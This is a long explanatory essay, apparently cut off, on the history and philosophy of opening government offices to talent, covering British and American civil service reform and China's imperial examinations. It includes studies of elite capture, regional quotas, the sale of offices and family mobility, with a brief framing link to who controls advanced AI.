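# Opening State Offices to Talent: China's Imperial Examinations, British and American Civil Service Reform, and the Control of AI

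## What does opening an office to talent mean?

Opening an office to talent means letting people compete for it on ability, regardless of family or connections. For most of recorded history, powerful posts went instead to the sons of previous holders, friends of ministers, or supporters of winning parties. Three states made well-known attempts to change this. Imperial China examined candidates for office from about 600 until 1905. Britain adopted competitive examinations for its civil service in the second half of the nineteenth century, after a report by Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan. The United States followed in 1883 with the Pendleton Act, which required examinations for some federal posts. Admirers of these systems say they took government away from a privileged few, while critics say they handed it to another privileged group or let the same one keep it through examinations.

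### Patronage, open competition and elite capture

Under patronage, someone powerful fills posts at their own discretion, usually through personal or political connections. According to The Hedgehog Review's *Meritocracy and Its Discontents* (2016), most people in eighteenth-century Britain accepted the practice as a fact of politics, and George III reputedly remarked that any man was fit for any government post he could get.

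The Secretary of State for the Colonies appointed the governors of Britain's colonies at his own discretion, according to *Thank you for your patronage* from the IGC, a research centre on economic growth. In *The Costs of Patronage*, the economist Guo Xu (2018) used personnel and public finance records from 1854 to 1966 to study the effect of connections. Under patronage, governors connected to their superior were more likely to get a colony with a higher salary. They also granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. These gaps in salary and performance disappeared after the government abolished patronage appointments, which suggests that the discretion was at fault and that well-connected men were not simply worse administrators.

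Officials appointed through patronage can still be capable. Voth and Xu, in *Patronage for Productivity*, studied the battle performance of more than 5,800 officers who rose to the top of the Royal Navy between 1690 and 1849, and found that those with family ties outperformed those without. A patron may know more about a candidate's character than an examiner could, and a loyal subordinate may be less inclined to put his own interest first, as Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage* notes. But the admirals in charge of promotions differed a good deal in how they used their discretion. Under patronage, the quality of an appointment depends on the patron, and a capable person without connections has no right to be considered.

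Open competition is an examination that any qualified person may sit, and the highest scorers get the posts. In the largest current example, 2.704 million people sat the written papers for posts in China's central government agencies on 29 November 2026, about 76 for every post, according to Xiong (2026) in *2027年度“国考”开考 270.4万人参加考试*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Someone still has to decide who is qualified. The recruiting agencies vetted applicants beforehand and passed 3.45 million of them for 35,700 posts, according to Sun (2026) in *China’s ‘strictest-ever’2027 civil service exam draws 3.45 million*. Candidates generally had to be between 18 and 38 years old, and the government reserved 24,600 of the posts for new university graduates. A system can also combine an examination with patronage through limited competition, in which people in power choose who may sit the examination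 by nominating them.

Elite capture occurs when an already advantaged group controls public offices and uses them to keep its advantage. (It is broader than regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the agency that is supposed to supervise it.) In the American South after the Civil War, for example, white politicians who controlled the state governments imposed literacy tests on voters, along with "grandfather clauses" that made a man's right to vote depend on whether his grandfather had had it. Black citizens lost most of their say over who held office. *Equality of Opportunity*, Gideon Elford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats these rules as a clear case of technical barriers designed to exclude people. Because one of these barriers was itself a test, the use of a test does not show whether an elite has lost control of public offices.

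### Two principles of opportunity

Napoleon took as his slogan *la carrière ouverte aux talents*, careers open to talents. In the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, Richard Arneson explains that this principle requires that anyone may apply for a post that confers advantage, that the selectors judge applications on their merits by criteria that suit the post, and that the best qualified applicant gets it. The principle rules out nepotism and caste, but not hierarchy itself.

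In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) argued that opening careers to talents is not enough. It gives everyone the same legal right of access to the better positions, but society does almost nothing to keep people's starting conditions similar, so wealth and upbringing shape who becomes able to compete. Rawls added a stronger requirement, which he called fair equality of opportunity. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of success, whatever class they were born into.

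A little notation makes the difference exact. Let *s* be a candidate's score on a test that is relevant to the post, *c* the class the candidate was born into, *t* native talent and *w* the willingness to use it. Then:

- careers open to talents: P(office | *s*, *c*) = P(office | *s*)
- fair equality of opportunity: P(office | *t*, *w*, *c*) = P(office | *t*, *w*)

Rawls asked for two conditions. The first is that, among people with equal scores, class makes no difference to who is appointed. An honest examiner can bring that about alone. The second is that equally talented people have equal prospects, which depends on everything that happened before the examination, including food, schooling, free time and encouragement at home. Either condition can hold without the other. Arneson imagines a society of two hostile groups with equal resources, each of which hires only its own members. Nobody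 judges applicants on their merits, yet the prejudices cancel out and equally talented people have equal prospects.

He also had an unusual reason for asking. Most arguments for selecting officials by ability appeal to good government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) describes this as the main ground in the Confucian tradition, which holds that power should go to the virtuous and talented because the people will be better cared for, and treats any gain in social mobility as a welcome side effect. Rawls's main reason, ahead of efficiency, was that people shut out of an office lose the chance to develop themselves through the exercise of responsibility. He thought they would be right to feel unjustly treated even if closing the office attracted better people and everyone gained from their work. An examination that drew excellent governors entirely from rich families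 could therefore satisfy the Confucian argument but not Rawls's.

Fair equality of opportunity is hard to achieve and hard even to measure. Rawls conceded that no society can fully carry it out while the family exists in some form, since home life affects how far abilities develop and even whether a child is willing to try. Elford adds that selectors want developed skill, not just native talent, and a tall natural athlete who has never practised basketball is hardly the best qualified person for the team. Examination results do not measure native talent, the *t* in the formula, separately from developed skill, so historians can only compare the family backgrounds of successful candidates with those of the wider population and argue about the causes of the gap.

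### The warrior society

The standard illustration of that gap comes from *The Idea of Equality* (first published in 1962), by the English philosopher Bernard Williams (2005). Williams imagines a society in which warriors enjoy great prestige and need great physical strength. They once came only from certain wealthy families, but egalitarian reformers now let anyone compete for the role in a suitable contest. The wealthy families still supply virtually all the warriors, because everyone else is too poor to eat properly and so too weak to win. When the reformers protest, the wealthy reply that the poor now have the opportunity. "We exclude people for being weak," they say, and it is just bad luck that the poor are also weak.

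Williams found this answer feeble, even cynical, because everyone in the story knows that poverty causes malnutrition and malnutrition causes weakness, and can suppose that a different distribution of wealth would help. From this he drew a general rule. A way of allocating posts falls short of equality of opportunity if it produces unequal results between sections of society and the losers suffer from a disadvantage that further reform could remove. Unequal results alone are not enough. Williams argued that we should count a curable disadvantage as something society has done to a person, not as part of the person. He applied the same reasoning to the "eleven-plus", an examination that English children sat at about eleven for places at academically selective grammar schools. Success in it rose with social class, and he thought environment explained much of the pattern.

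So a state can hold an honest contest, publish the rules, and turn nobody away, and the same families can still win. In the terms above, careers are then open to talents, but fair equality of opportunity fails. The wording of an edict or statute that opens an office is therefore weak evidence of who later held it.

A defender of the contest has a better reply than the one Williams wrote for the rich. An army of underfed men may lose the war, and the poor would be among the dead. On this view, the reformers should feed the poor and leave the contest alone. Williams could agree with most of that, since he objected to the claim that opportunity had become equal, not to testing warriors for strength.

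Another reply is that the new rule changes who becomes a warrior in some cases. Under the old rule, the feeble son of a warrior family became a warrior and the strongest ploughman in the country could not. Now the feeble son loses his place, and an exceptional ploughman can take it. "Virtually all" leaves room for a few newcomers, and in an actual state a few may matter, both for the work they do and for the ambitions they encourage in others.

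The defender can also ask where the equalizing should stop. Arneson lists measures the society might take: extra food for those with poor diets, scholarships to military academies, coaches in every village. He suggests that at some point the complaint that only the rich have a chance starts to sound unconvincing. Elford shows why the complaint may never disappear entirely. Once every school teaches swordsmanship, rich parents start paying for private lessons, and the gap opens again. Williams imagined a world where surgery could correct inherited differences in ability but only the wealthy could afford it. Matching everything that ambitious parents do for their children would take a great deal of public money or interference in family life. Arneson thinks heavy spending on the schooling of poor children could narrow the gap considerably without inspectors in the home, but he grants that the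 ideal competes with other values.

Together, these are good reasons to keep the contest. They give much less support to the claim that it broke the hold of the rich on the warrior class, because that claim needs evidence about the contest's results.

### Four questions in one

Two historians can correctly give opposite answers when asked whether opening offices to talent curbed elite capture, because one has counted recruits and the other has looked at who gave the orders. The question combines at least four others, which need separate answers.

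One meaning of opening an office to talent is a change in who enters it. The evidence comes from comparing recruits' family backgrounds with those of the population they came from and of recruits before the reform.

Another question is who reaches the top. Entrance examinations usually fill junior posts, and promotion may still depend on favour. The governors Xu studied were senior officials, and patronage helped decide which of them got the better-paid colonies. Or suppose Williams's reformers do feed the poor, and half of the new warriors are now farmers' children, but the king still picks his generals from among his cousins. If we counted only recruits, the reform would look like a great success, even though farmers' children still couldn't become generals.

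Who designs and marks the test also matters. The principle that the best qualified should win does not define "qualified". In Elford's example, if each worker in a factory stays at one station, the best applicants are specialists; if workers rotate, the best applicants are versatile. Whoever organizes the work therefore partly determines who gets hired. Arneson describes two lawyers who apply to a firm, one better at law and the other from a wealthy family with friends who will bring in business. If the firm counts future revenue as merit, the second lawyer's connections become a qualification, although the principle was meant to exclude them. The old families in the warrior society could likewise favour their own children by adding horsemanship to the contest, since they own the horses. Written examinations help people with good schooling but few connections, and do nothing for an able person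 who never learned to read. An examiner who recognizes a candidate's handwriting can also favour a friend while appearing to mark fairly.

The last question is whom officeholders answer to, meaning who can promote, pay or dismiss them. This is almost independent of how they were chosen. As Arneson observes, even the post of autocrat could be open to all applicants, with the fittest candidate winning, and a communist party could admit members by competitive examination. Both arrangements would satisfy careers open to talents without making power any more accountable to the people under it. A ruler may favor examinations because a recruit without a powerful family depends on him for everything. Such a reform would weaken the aristocracy and also remove a check on the throne. An examined official with a secure post is harder for a patron to corrupt but also harder for the public to remove, whereas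 an official who owes his job to a party loses it when voters turn the party out.

The main dates are these:

- 622: The Tang dynasty lets candidates put themselves forward for the state examinations, which had begun under the Sui dynasty (581–618).
- 1854: The Northcote-Trevelyan report recommends competitive examinations for the British civil service. A year earlier, during a debate in the House of Lords, the Chinese system had served as a model for reformers, as Engelsberg Ideas' *Confucius, competition and modern China’s misuse of meritocracy* recounts.
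- 1870: Britain makes open competition the normal way into most home departments.
- 1883: The United States passes the Pendleton Act.
- 1905: China abolishes the imperial examinations.

People now ask the same question about the posts that control advanced AI, because a small number of company leaders and officials make decisions that affect everyone, and few of them won their positions in a contest open to outsiders.

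## How did China's imperial examinations work?

For some eight centuries before 622, a man who wanted a post in the Chinese government usually needed someone already in power to recommend him. Under the Han dynasty (202 BCE–220 CE), officials nominated men from their districts whom they considered virtuous or able. In choosing them, officials paid close attention to local notables, who met to discuss and rate the young men of the area. The nominees then sat an examination in the capital. China therefore had tests for office long before the imperial examinations, but only nominees could compete.

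Civil war scattered these notables at the end of the second century. Around 220 the rulers of northern China added a system in which an official called a rectifier graded the educated men of each locality from one to nine every three years. The grade decided a man's first post and usually how high he could rise. A rectifier had to come from the place he judged and hold a post in the central government, and most men who met both conditions belonged to the leading local families. The result was elite capture, as rectifiers gave high grades to men of their own class, who reached senior posts and then influenced the choice of the next rectifiers.

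In the sixth century, northern rulers let the grading system decline and went back to examining nominees. In 607 an emperor of the Sui dynasty ordered officials of the fifth rank and above to nominate candidates. In 622 Gaozu, the first Tang emperor, issued much the same order but added that talented men whom nobody had nominated should put themselves forward, which allowed most adult men to compete without a sponsor.

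Gaozu's reasons were probably practical. He had founded his dynasty only four years earlier, during a civil war, and he had to fill posts all over the country while knowing little about who was able. The Tang histories record no protest from the great families, or even a debate. Connections still mattered. When a local government chose Zhang Chujin for the examination in the capital, he offered his place to his brother. Xu Shiji, a powerful ally of the emperor, heard of this and nominated both brothers "to pass". The brothers were related to one of Xu's former colleagues, but the chroniclers told the story to praise Zhang's modesty and Xu's eye for talent.

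### A candidate's path

The examinations took their mature form under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties. *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Affirmative Action* (Xue and Zhang, 2025) describes the route a Qing candidate followed. A boy began learning characters and simple moral lessons at about eight. He then memorized the Four Books and the Five Classics, the core of the Confucian canon, and finally practised the "eight-legged essay", a composition in a fixed number of parts. After this schooling, he faced three levels of examination. The historian Zhang Zhongli estimated the typical age of candidates at each level.

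| Examination | Place | Degree | Typical age on passing | What the degree gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefectural | Prefectural capital | *shengyuan* | 24 | A place in an official school and entry to the provincial examination |
| Provincial | Provincial capital | *juren* | 31 | Entry to the metropolitan examination and a slim chance of a post |
| Metropolitan | National capital | *jinshi* | 33–36 | Eligibility for high office |

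A man who earned the highest degree, the *jinshi*, had studied for at least 25 years, and holders of a first degree lived to about 60 on average. By the late nineteenth century about 3 million men, or one adult male in fifty, sat the lowest examinations each year, but the government awarded only a few hundred *jinshi* degrees every three years.

The odds of passing had worsened over time. According to the historian John Chaffee, half of the candidates passed the prefectural stage in 1009, under the Song dynasty (960–1279), but only one in 200 did in 1275. Candidates who reached the capital had better odds. The eleventh-century scholar Shen Kuo wrote that some fortune-tellers there told every candidate he would fail. About seven in ten did, so these fortune-tellers gained a reputation for skill and honesty.

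Passing the metropolitan examination did not guarantee a quick appointment. Senior officials and the emperor ranked the new graduates in a palace examination. About a quarter of them then entered the Hanlin Academy through another test, and its members worked close to the emperor and won promotion faster. The others joined a queue at the Ministry of Personnel, where some waited for years.

### Officials' sons and hidden names

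Under the Tang, candidates sent examiners samples of their poems and essays before the examination, so an examiner could decide in advance whom he wanted to pass. People accepted this because examiners were supposed to take reputation and character into account. But it made the competition less open by favouring men who could get an introduction.

By the late eighth century, emperors had begun to worry that too many graduates were high officials' sons. In 789 the emperor demoted an examiner for awarding too many degrees to them. In the ninth century emperors regularly reviewed new pass lists and ordered examiners to strike off well-connected men, or made them retake the examination. Under Emperor Wuzong (r. 840–846), the chief minister Li Deyu went furthest and tried to reserve the examinations for men from humbler families.

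Du Mu, one of China's most famous poets, complained about this policy in an essay he sent to a provincial governor in 846. He was the grandson of a chief minister and had passed the examination himself at 25, in fifth place. He wrote that officials' sons were now "hiding like fish in deep waters or mice in burrows". He argued that the founders of the dynasty had wanted talent from any family, noble or humble, and he listed seventy great men of antiquity who had come from privileged homes. Since such men had served the state well, he saw no reason to assume that their successors could have no talent.

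Du Mu had a good case on the narrow principle of careers open to talents, since Li's policy turned good candidates away because of their birth. Wuzong and Li seem to have reasoned that powerful fathers could help their sons in so many other ways that equal treatment in the examinations would leave most of the advantage in place. But even Wuzong thought the examiners went too far when they let no official's son pass.

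The problem continued after the Tang dynasty. In 985 the Song emperor Taizong found relatives of three senior officials on a pass list and cancelled their degrees. He said that even if they had real talent, people would think he was playing favourites.

Song rulers later adopted a less crude defence by preventing examiners from knowing whose work they were reading. They banned candidates from circulating their writings in the capital before the examination, so that examiners could not pick favourites in advance. Officials covered the names on the papers, and clerks recopied every script so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. Bribery and cheating could bring demotion, flogging, exile or even death. Unlike Li Deyu's policy, anonymous marking gave capable sons of officials a fair chance, as well as an answer to anyone who said their fathers had arranged their results.

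The Song government also ended local officials' freedom to recommend candidates. In *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) used prefecture data from 960 to 1127 to study the combined effect of this change and anonymous marking. They compared places with prominent elite families, where manipulation was more likely, with places without them, before and after the reforms. If powerful families had been manipulating the process, commoners should have gained most where those families lived.

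Chen and colleagues found that commoners' share of successful candidates rose and that commoners narrowed the gap with elite candidates in scholarship and political achievement. Lower standards would probably have produced more commoner graduates with weaker records, so the narrower gap suggests that the old process had been passing over able people. Unrest also fell in the same prefectures. The comparison assumes that the two kinds of prefecture would otherwise have developed alike, which is a strong assumption for a period in which printing and schooling were spreading fast.

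Anonymity did not fully end favouritism. *Favoritism in Meritocracy* finds that in the Ming palace examination, candidates from the same prefecture or province as a grand secretary, one of the top officials in the central government, were more likely to receive a high tier of the degree and a place at the Hanlin Academy. Connections could also form during the examination itself. *Meritocracy and the Networks It Forged* follows 24,269 participants in 112 national examinations under the Qing. Strong results and ties to a powerful examiner both raised a man's chance of high office. The ties helped most when the results were also good, so success that partly depended on connections could look like pure merit.

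### A narrower syllabus and more schools

Hiding candidates' names did not remove the advantage of a boy who wrote better because he grew up in a house full of books. The Tang examinations had emphasized poetry and prose, which left much to the examiner's taste and rewarded a cultivated upbringing. Song officials argued over whether to keep these subjects. The Ming dropped poetry, required an official interpretation of the Confucian classics, and made the eight-legged essay the only permitted form. A fixed set of texts and a fixed format made it clearer to poor families what their sons had to learn, although there is no direct evidence that rulers narrowed the syllabus for that reason.

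The change had drawbacks. Publishers sold huge collections of model essays, and some candidates read those and neglected the classics. The classics also contained little about how to run a county. In *The Myth of Meritocracy*, Peng counted the characters in the examination texts and found that those for "human", "heaven" and "virtue" appeared far more often than any to do with administration.

State schools could reduce the same disadvantage. The Song government paid for schools in the prefectures, and Ming emperors ordered one in every county. Cheaper paper and printing also let more families afford books. But under the Qing, as Xue and Zhang explain, the official schools admitted only men who already had the first degree, so until about the age of 24 a student depended on his parents, his lineage or a community school. As in Williams's story of the warriors, the contest was open to people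 who could not afford to prepare for it. Elman (2013) argues in *The Civil Examination System in Late Imperial China, 1400–1900* that the state never aimed to turn peasants into officials.

### Regional quotas

The gap between regions caused the bloodiest dispute. In 1397, at one of the first examinations of the Ming dynasty, all fifty-one successful candidates came from the south. The founding emperor was furious and ordered an investigation. He executed several senior officials, banished others, read all the papers himself, and passed another sixty-one men, all from the north.

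The south was much richer and could spend more on education, so an all-southern list was not proof of fraud. The emperor and most of his generals were southerners themselves, so he was not favoring his own people. He probably wanted the north to have a stake in his government. Officials had been arguing over regional quotas since at least 1066, when Sima Guang called for them and Ouyang Xiu wanted the best papers to win wherever they came from.

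Ming rulers eventually sided with Sima Guang. In 1425 they reserved 60% of the places in the metropolitan examination for the south and 40% for the north. In 1454 they changed the split to 55% for the south, 35% for the north and 10% for a central region. *Redressing Regional Inequality through Institutional Change* credits the Ming quotas with reducing regional inequality, but large gaps remained. Guizhou, a south-western province with a large ethnic minority population, produced nine *jinshi* from 1650 to 1710.

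In 1712 the Kangxi emperor told his officials to divide passes in the metropolitan examination among the provinces according to how many candidates each one sent. A province with 5% of the candidates would get about 5% of the degrees, so a man in effect competed only against others from his own province. The officials held an extra metropolitan examination the next year to apply the rule, but they did not change the lower-level examinations.

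Xue and Zhang used this change to study the effects of quotas. They collected records of 16,073 men who became *jinshi* between 1650 and 1840, and measured how much each province's share of its region's degrees changed after the reform. The changes ranged from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 10. They compared prefectures in provinces that gained more with those in provinces that gained less or lost share, allowing for differences in geography, population density and earlier quotas. They estimate that a 10-point gain brought a prefecture about 0.006 extra *jinshi* per 10,000 inhabitants each decade, roughly a quarter of the average.

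Xue and Zhang found that after 1712, the ranks graduates reached rose most in prefectures of the provinces that gained most from the quotas. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the quotas had let in weaker officials.

These results do not establish that the new men were better, though. The researchers had career records for only about 30% of the graduates, and they counted a prefecture with no recorded official as zero, so part of the rise may just mean that more prefectures had an official at all. Once they adjusted for examination rank, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. But the graduates from these provinces did no worse on any measure, and there was no more unrest in the places they governed than elsewhere.

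The gains were uneven within each province. Prefectures that had produced many *jinshi* before 1650 took a disproportionate share of the new places, while weaker ones gained little. In an earlier version of the paper, Xue and Zhang (2023) traced almost all of this gap to prefectures where no organization paid candidates' travel costs. The journey to the capital could take months, and where an organization helped pay for it, prefectures with a weak record benefited from the reform about as much as strong ones.

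Quotas also gave candidates a reason to lie about where they lived. Qing officials asked for tax registration and for proof of a family house and ancestral graves in the area. Candidates had to vouch for one another in groups of five, and a degree holder had to vouch for them. From 1792, officials required a second degree holder in case the candidate had bribed the first. In some counties, a special censor listened to candidates' accents.

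### Ways around the examinations

A family could also bypass the examinations. The oldest way was the protection privilege (*yin*), which let a high official place a son or other relative in office. It survived long after the Song had introduced anonymous marking. In 1213, by Chaffee's figures, 52.5% of administrative officials in ranks six to nine, the lowest four of the nine ranks, had entered through protection, while 40.8% held a *jinshi* degree. Men who entered through protection seldom rose very far.

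The Ming cut back this privilege. Until 1467, every civil official in the top seven ranks could protect one son or grandson after enough years of satisfactory service. After that, the government limited the right mainly to the top three ranks, and the heir had to pass a qualifying test just to enter the imperial academy. By 1764, according to the historian Ho Ping-ti, protection accounted for just 1% of local officials in ranks four to seven, while 72.5% had come through the examinations and 22.4% had bought their way in.

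Other counts show a smaller role for the examinations. Peng traced 9,380 prefects who served under the Qing and found that 57% had entered by examination, about 13% by purchase and 4% through their fathers' position. Another 23% were Manchus, members of the ruling ethnic group, who could bypass the standard examinations. The two sets of figures cover different posts and periods, so they do not contradict each other. Later, between 1850 and 1912, purchasers and members of the Eight Banners, the hereditary Manchu-led military organization, together made up most of China's civil officials.

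In *Power for a Price*, Lawrence Zhang (2022) challenges historians' long-held view that the sale of offices was either corruption or only an emergency measure. His new evidence includes a list from 1798 of more than 10,900 buyers. The state ran the sales and kept the money. A buyer usually got only a place in the pool from which the government filled vacancies, and his superiors could dismiss him if he did badly. In France, by contrast, an officeholder owned his post and could sell it. Campbell (2023) notes in a review of the book that the Chinese government named rounds of sales after floods and other disasters but increasingly spent the proceeds on ordinary expenses.

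The buyers were often the same families who did well in the examinations. They prepared some sons for the examinations and bought degrees for others, which was especially useful to a lineage trying to keep its position after an early success. Graduates bought offices too. A *juren* might pay to avoid waiting decades for a post, and even some *jinshi* paid for a particular promotion or transfer. Because a rich family could buy a position for a son who failed, honest marking threatened its standing less than one would expect from the low pass rates.

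According to Campbell, there is little evidence that officials who had bought their degrees or posts performed worse than examination graduates before the mid-nineteenth century. They rarely reached high office because the rules barred them from it. The Yongzheng emperor, who ruled from 1722 to 1735, doubted that examinations produced better officials. He kept selling degrees and posts even when the treasury was full, partly because he found that buyers formed fewer cliques and were easier to remove. He relied on strict reviews of their work. In the nineteenth century his successors sold so many degrees and offices that buyers faced very long waits, prices collapsed, and the government eventually abolished the system.

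## Who rose through the Chinese examinations?

Historians have argued since the 1930s about how many outsiders the examinations brought into government. In 1938 Karl Wittfogel read the biographies of officials in the dynastic histories and concluded that the examinations may have let in some "fresh blood", but that most officials came from officials' families. In 1947 Edward Kracke found more outsiders than Wittfogel had. He used pre-Ming lists of *jinshi* that described the careers of each man's father, grandfather and great-grandfather, and looked for men with no official among the three. In *The Ladder of Success in Imperial China* (1962), Ho Ping-ti applied a similar method to the Ming and Qing, and also found more movement into the elite than people had expected.

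Robert Hartwell and Robert Hymes thought the examinations mostly reproduced the existing elite, and Hymes stressed marriage ties. An uncle could pay for a candidate's tutor and a father-in-law could introduce him to a minister, but neither appears in a list of direct male ancestors. Benjamin Elman doubted that the legal right to compete meant much, because the examinations required a command of classical Chinese that boys from families with little tradition of reading were unlikely to acquire.

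### How far to look for relatives

Ho's own results depended on what he counted as a new family. Under the Qing, 37.2% of *jinshi* had no father, grandfather or great-grandfather who had held office or earned more than the first degree. But even a father with only a first degree could teach his son, and if we also exclude families with a first degree, the figure falls to 19.1%.

Men who passed a provincial examination in the same year regarded each other as classmates and compiled directories of their families and careers. Huang (2016), in *Essays in Economic History and Applied Microeconomics*, used the directories of 14 examinations held between 1810 and 1870 in Jiangnan, a rich region on the lower Yangzi, which gave family details for 1,834 graduates. Thirty percent of these men had a father without a degree, but only 14% had no degree holder among their father, grandfather and great-grandfather.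 So more than half of the men whose fathers had no degree had a grandfather or great-grandfather who held one.

*Kin Networks and Exam Degree Attainment in 19th Century China*, a preprint by Cameron Campbell, Qin Xue and Shengbin Wei, extends the search to uncles, cousins, nephews and relatives by marriage. It covers 950,927 relatives of 34,313 degree holders. Many men with no degree or office among their three direct ancestors had another senior relative with a degree. According to Frog in Well's *Passing the Exams* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, only 28.4% of *jinshi* reported no relative with a degree, and 32.9% reported ten or more.

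A wider search always finds more degree holders, so part of this result comes from the method. The men in the preprint listed about 28 relatives each, and at most about one man in a hundred held a degree in the nineteenth century, whether earned or bought. If degrees had been distributed at random and all 28 relatives had been adult men, then by a rough calculation about a quarter of graduates would have had a degree holder among them. Among the *jinshi*, 71.6% did. The *jinshi* may have listed more relatives than men with lower degrees did, but that could hardly explain the whole gap, so Hymes was right to look beyond the direct male line.

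### A boy's chances

All these figures describe the men who passed. They don't measure how likely a boy from a particular kind of family was to pass. 30% of provincial graduates had fathers without degrees, but so did roughly 99% of all boys, so the sons of degree holders were much more likely to succeed.

Huang estimated the chances with Bayes' rule:

P(pass | father's status) = P(father's status | pass) × P(pass) / P(father's status)

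Sons of provincial graduates made up 10% of new provincial graduates. If the number of graduates stayed the same from one generation to the next and each graduate had two sons on average, then every 100 graduates had 200 sons, of whom 10 passed. A son's chance was therefore 5%. The same method gives much lower chances for everyone else.

| Father's degree | Share of provincial graduates | Son's estimated chance of passing |
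|---|---|---|
| Provincial or national | 10% | 5.0% |
| Prefectural | 33% | 0.60% |
| Purchased | 27% | 0.54% |
| None | 30% | 0.002% |
| None, counting only sons with a classical education | 30% | 0.06% |

A provincial graduate's son was about 2,500 times as likely to pass as the son of a man without a degree. Most of the gap arose early. Among sons of men without degrees, those with a classical education had about thirty times the average chance of passing, and only 3 or 4% of men received one. Among educated boys, those whose fathers had passed the prefectural examination were about ten times as likely to pass as those whose fathers had no degree. Sons of provincial graduates were about eight times as likely to pass as the sons of prefectural graduates.

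The estimates depend on assumptions about how many sons each kind of father had, but Huang could check one of the estimates. A directory of the class of 1870, updated in 1906, listed 668 sons of provincial graduates. The method predicted that 4.5% of them would pass the provincial examination, and 4.0% did.

Graduates' sons could have done better without any cheating by examiners, since they grew up with a teacher in the house and may have inherited some of their fathers' ability. But inherited ability cannot plausibly explain why about 96% of boys never competed. By Rawls's standard of fair equality of opportunity, the system failed mainly before the first examination, which supports Elman's argument.

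### Staying at the top

Ho also argued that successful families could not protect incompetent heirs for long. One of his examples was the family of Zhang Ying (1638–1708), a grand secretary from Tongcheng county in Anhui province. All six of Zhang's sons held degrees, and five held office. Five generations later, only 30% of his male descendants had a degree and 19% held office.

But the family had also grown, from 6 men to 113. It had 34 degree holders in the generation of Zhang's great-grandsons and 34 again three generations later, although it had bought 20 of the later degrees. Ho concluded from the percentages that the family had declined, while Huang concluded from the number of degrees that it had kept its place, since even 30% was about thirty times the rate among men in general. Zhang himself had worked to keep the family's place. While serving in Beijing, he required his sons to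 write nine essays a month and send them to him for correction, and he warned them not to get anyone else to write them.

Tongcheng also provides some of the best evidence on ordinary families. Shiue (2025), in *Social Mobility in the Long Run*, used the genealogies of seven clans there to follow about 9,800 men over 18 generations, from about 1300 to 1900. About 70% were commoners, and 0.2% were *jinshi*. About 7% of *jinshi* fathers had a son who also became one, and one in three sons of *jinshi* stayed in the top 2% of the county's status ranking.

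Shiue's 7% measures how often fathers passed their success on, so it is not comparable to Ho's well-known finding that only 7.1% of 22,577 Ming *jinshi* came from households registered as scholars. Ho's figure is also weaker evidence of an open elite than it seemed, because registration was a legal category, and a family registered under another heading could still own land and books. Shiue concludes that status persisted strongly among the top groups. A son chosen at random would have had a one in fifty chance of reaching the top 2%, compared with one in three for the son of a *jinshi*.

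Shiue also estimated that sons kept, on average, about 70% of their father's advantage in the early generations and 40% in the late ones. If only fathers mattered, a man would keep about 34% of his great-grandfather's advantage at the first rate (0.7³) and 6% at the second (0.4³).

Grandfathers mattered too, so these calculations overstate how quickly status faded. Huang looked at men whose fathers had no degree. Among those with a grandfather who had passed the prefectural examination, 11% passed the provincial one, compared with 4% of those whose grandfather had no degree either. All of these men were fathers of later graduates, so both percentages are far too high for the general population. Still, the gap suggests that a family could go a generation without a degree and keep some of its advantage.

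Mobility in Tongcheng stayed low until the mid-seventeenth century, after which fewer sons of poor families stayed poor and fewer sons of very rich families stayed very rich. Men had been able to nominate themselves for the examinations for a thousand years by then, so open entry alone cannot explain the timing. Shiue links the change to early Qing policies and to how well skills and education paid. Other historians credit wider participation in the examinations, or the late Ming breakdown of rules that tied families to particular occupations.

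### Aristocrats and ministers

Although the examinations did little for farmers, they could still have weakened the most powerful families. The Tang dynasty is the best place to test this, because aristocratic clans and open examinations coexisted. In *Social mobility in the Tang Dynasty as the Imperial Examination rose*, Wen, Wang and Hout (2024) studied epitaphs, stone slabs that families inscribed with a dead relative's ancestry and career and buried with the body. They collected 3,640 epitaphs of men, 2,636 of which had all the information they needed, and scored each man's final office from 0 (no office) to 19 (the highest rank).

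Among men who died before 690, when Empress Wu took the throne, members of prominent aristocratic branches finished about two points higher than comparable men without such ancestry, and passing the examination made no measurable difference. Among those who died later, aristocratic ancestry no longer helped, while men who had passed the examination finished about two points higher than similar men who had not.

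A father's rank continued to matter after 690, but mainly for sons without a degree. Over the whole dynasty, each extra point in a father's rank was associated with an extra 0.28 points in his son's rank if the son had not passed the examinations. For sons who had passed, the association was 0.08 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Historians such as Nicolas Tackett have argued instead that the aristocracy kept its advantage until rebels wiped much of it out at the end of the ninth century. The disagreement is partly about who was an aristocrat. Many successful men falsely claimed famous ancestors, and anyone with the common surname Li could say he belonged to the great Li family of Longxi. Wen and colleagues counted a man as an aristocrat only if reliable genealogies connected him to a prominent branch. By that standard, 38% of the graduates in the epitaphs were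 aristocrats, far fewer than earlier historians had thought.

This was still more than the aristocrats' share of the whole sample, about a quarter. Wen and colleagues found no aristocratic advantage in passing once they compared men with similar fathers, grandfathers, marriage ties and regional origins. But old families helped their sons partly through high-ranking relatives and good marriages, so this comparison may hide part of the advantage.

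Pedigree had also stopped helping men born around the middle of the seventh century, before the examinations had much influence on careers. The examinations may therefore have taken the place of aristocratic privilege without causing its decline.

The share of chief ministers who had entered government through the examinations rose from less than 22% in the mid-seventh century to 85% in the ninth. In records of more than 2,000 ministers, the officials who ran the central government directly under the emperor, the share whose fathers had held office fell from between 60% and 80% in the seventh century to less than 20% under the Qing, the last dynasty. The share who placed at least one son in office fell from about 49% before 1200 to 5.6% after the sixteenth century.

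The 5.6% is probably too low, because records of junior officials are uneven and the calculation includes ministers whose sons do not appear in them. But the share of ministers whose sons became ministers also fell, and the records of ministerial posts are much more complete.

Ministers' sons increasingly needed degrees of their own. Before the fourteenth century, those with a *jinshi* degree were about 24 percentage points more likely to hold office than those without one. Afterwards the gap was 58 points, as the government cut back the protection privilege. Together with the figures on fathers, this is good evidence that the examinations made it harder to keep the highest offices in one family. But the men who took those offices were seldom farmers' sons, because preparation cost so much.

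### From powerful families to rich regions

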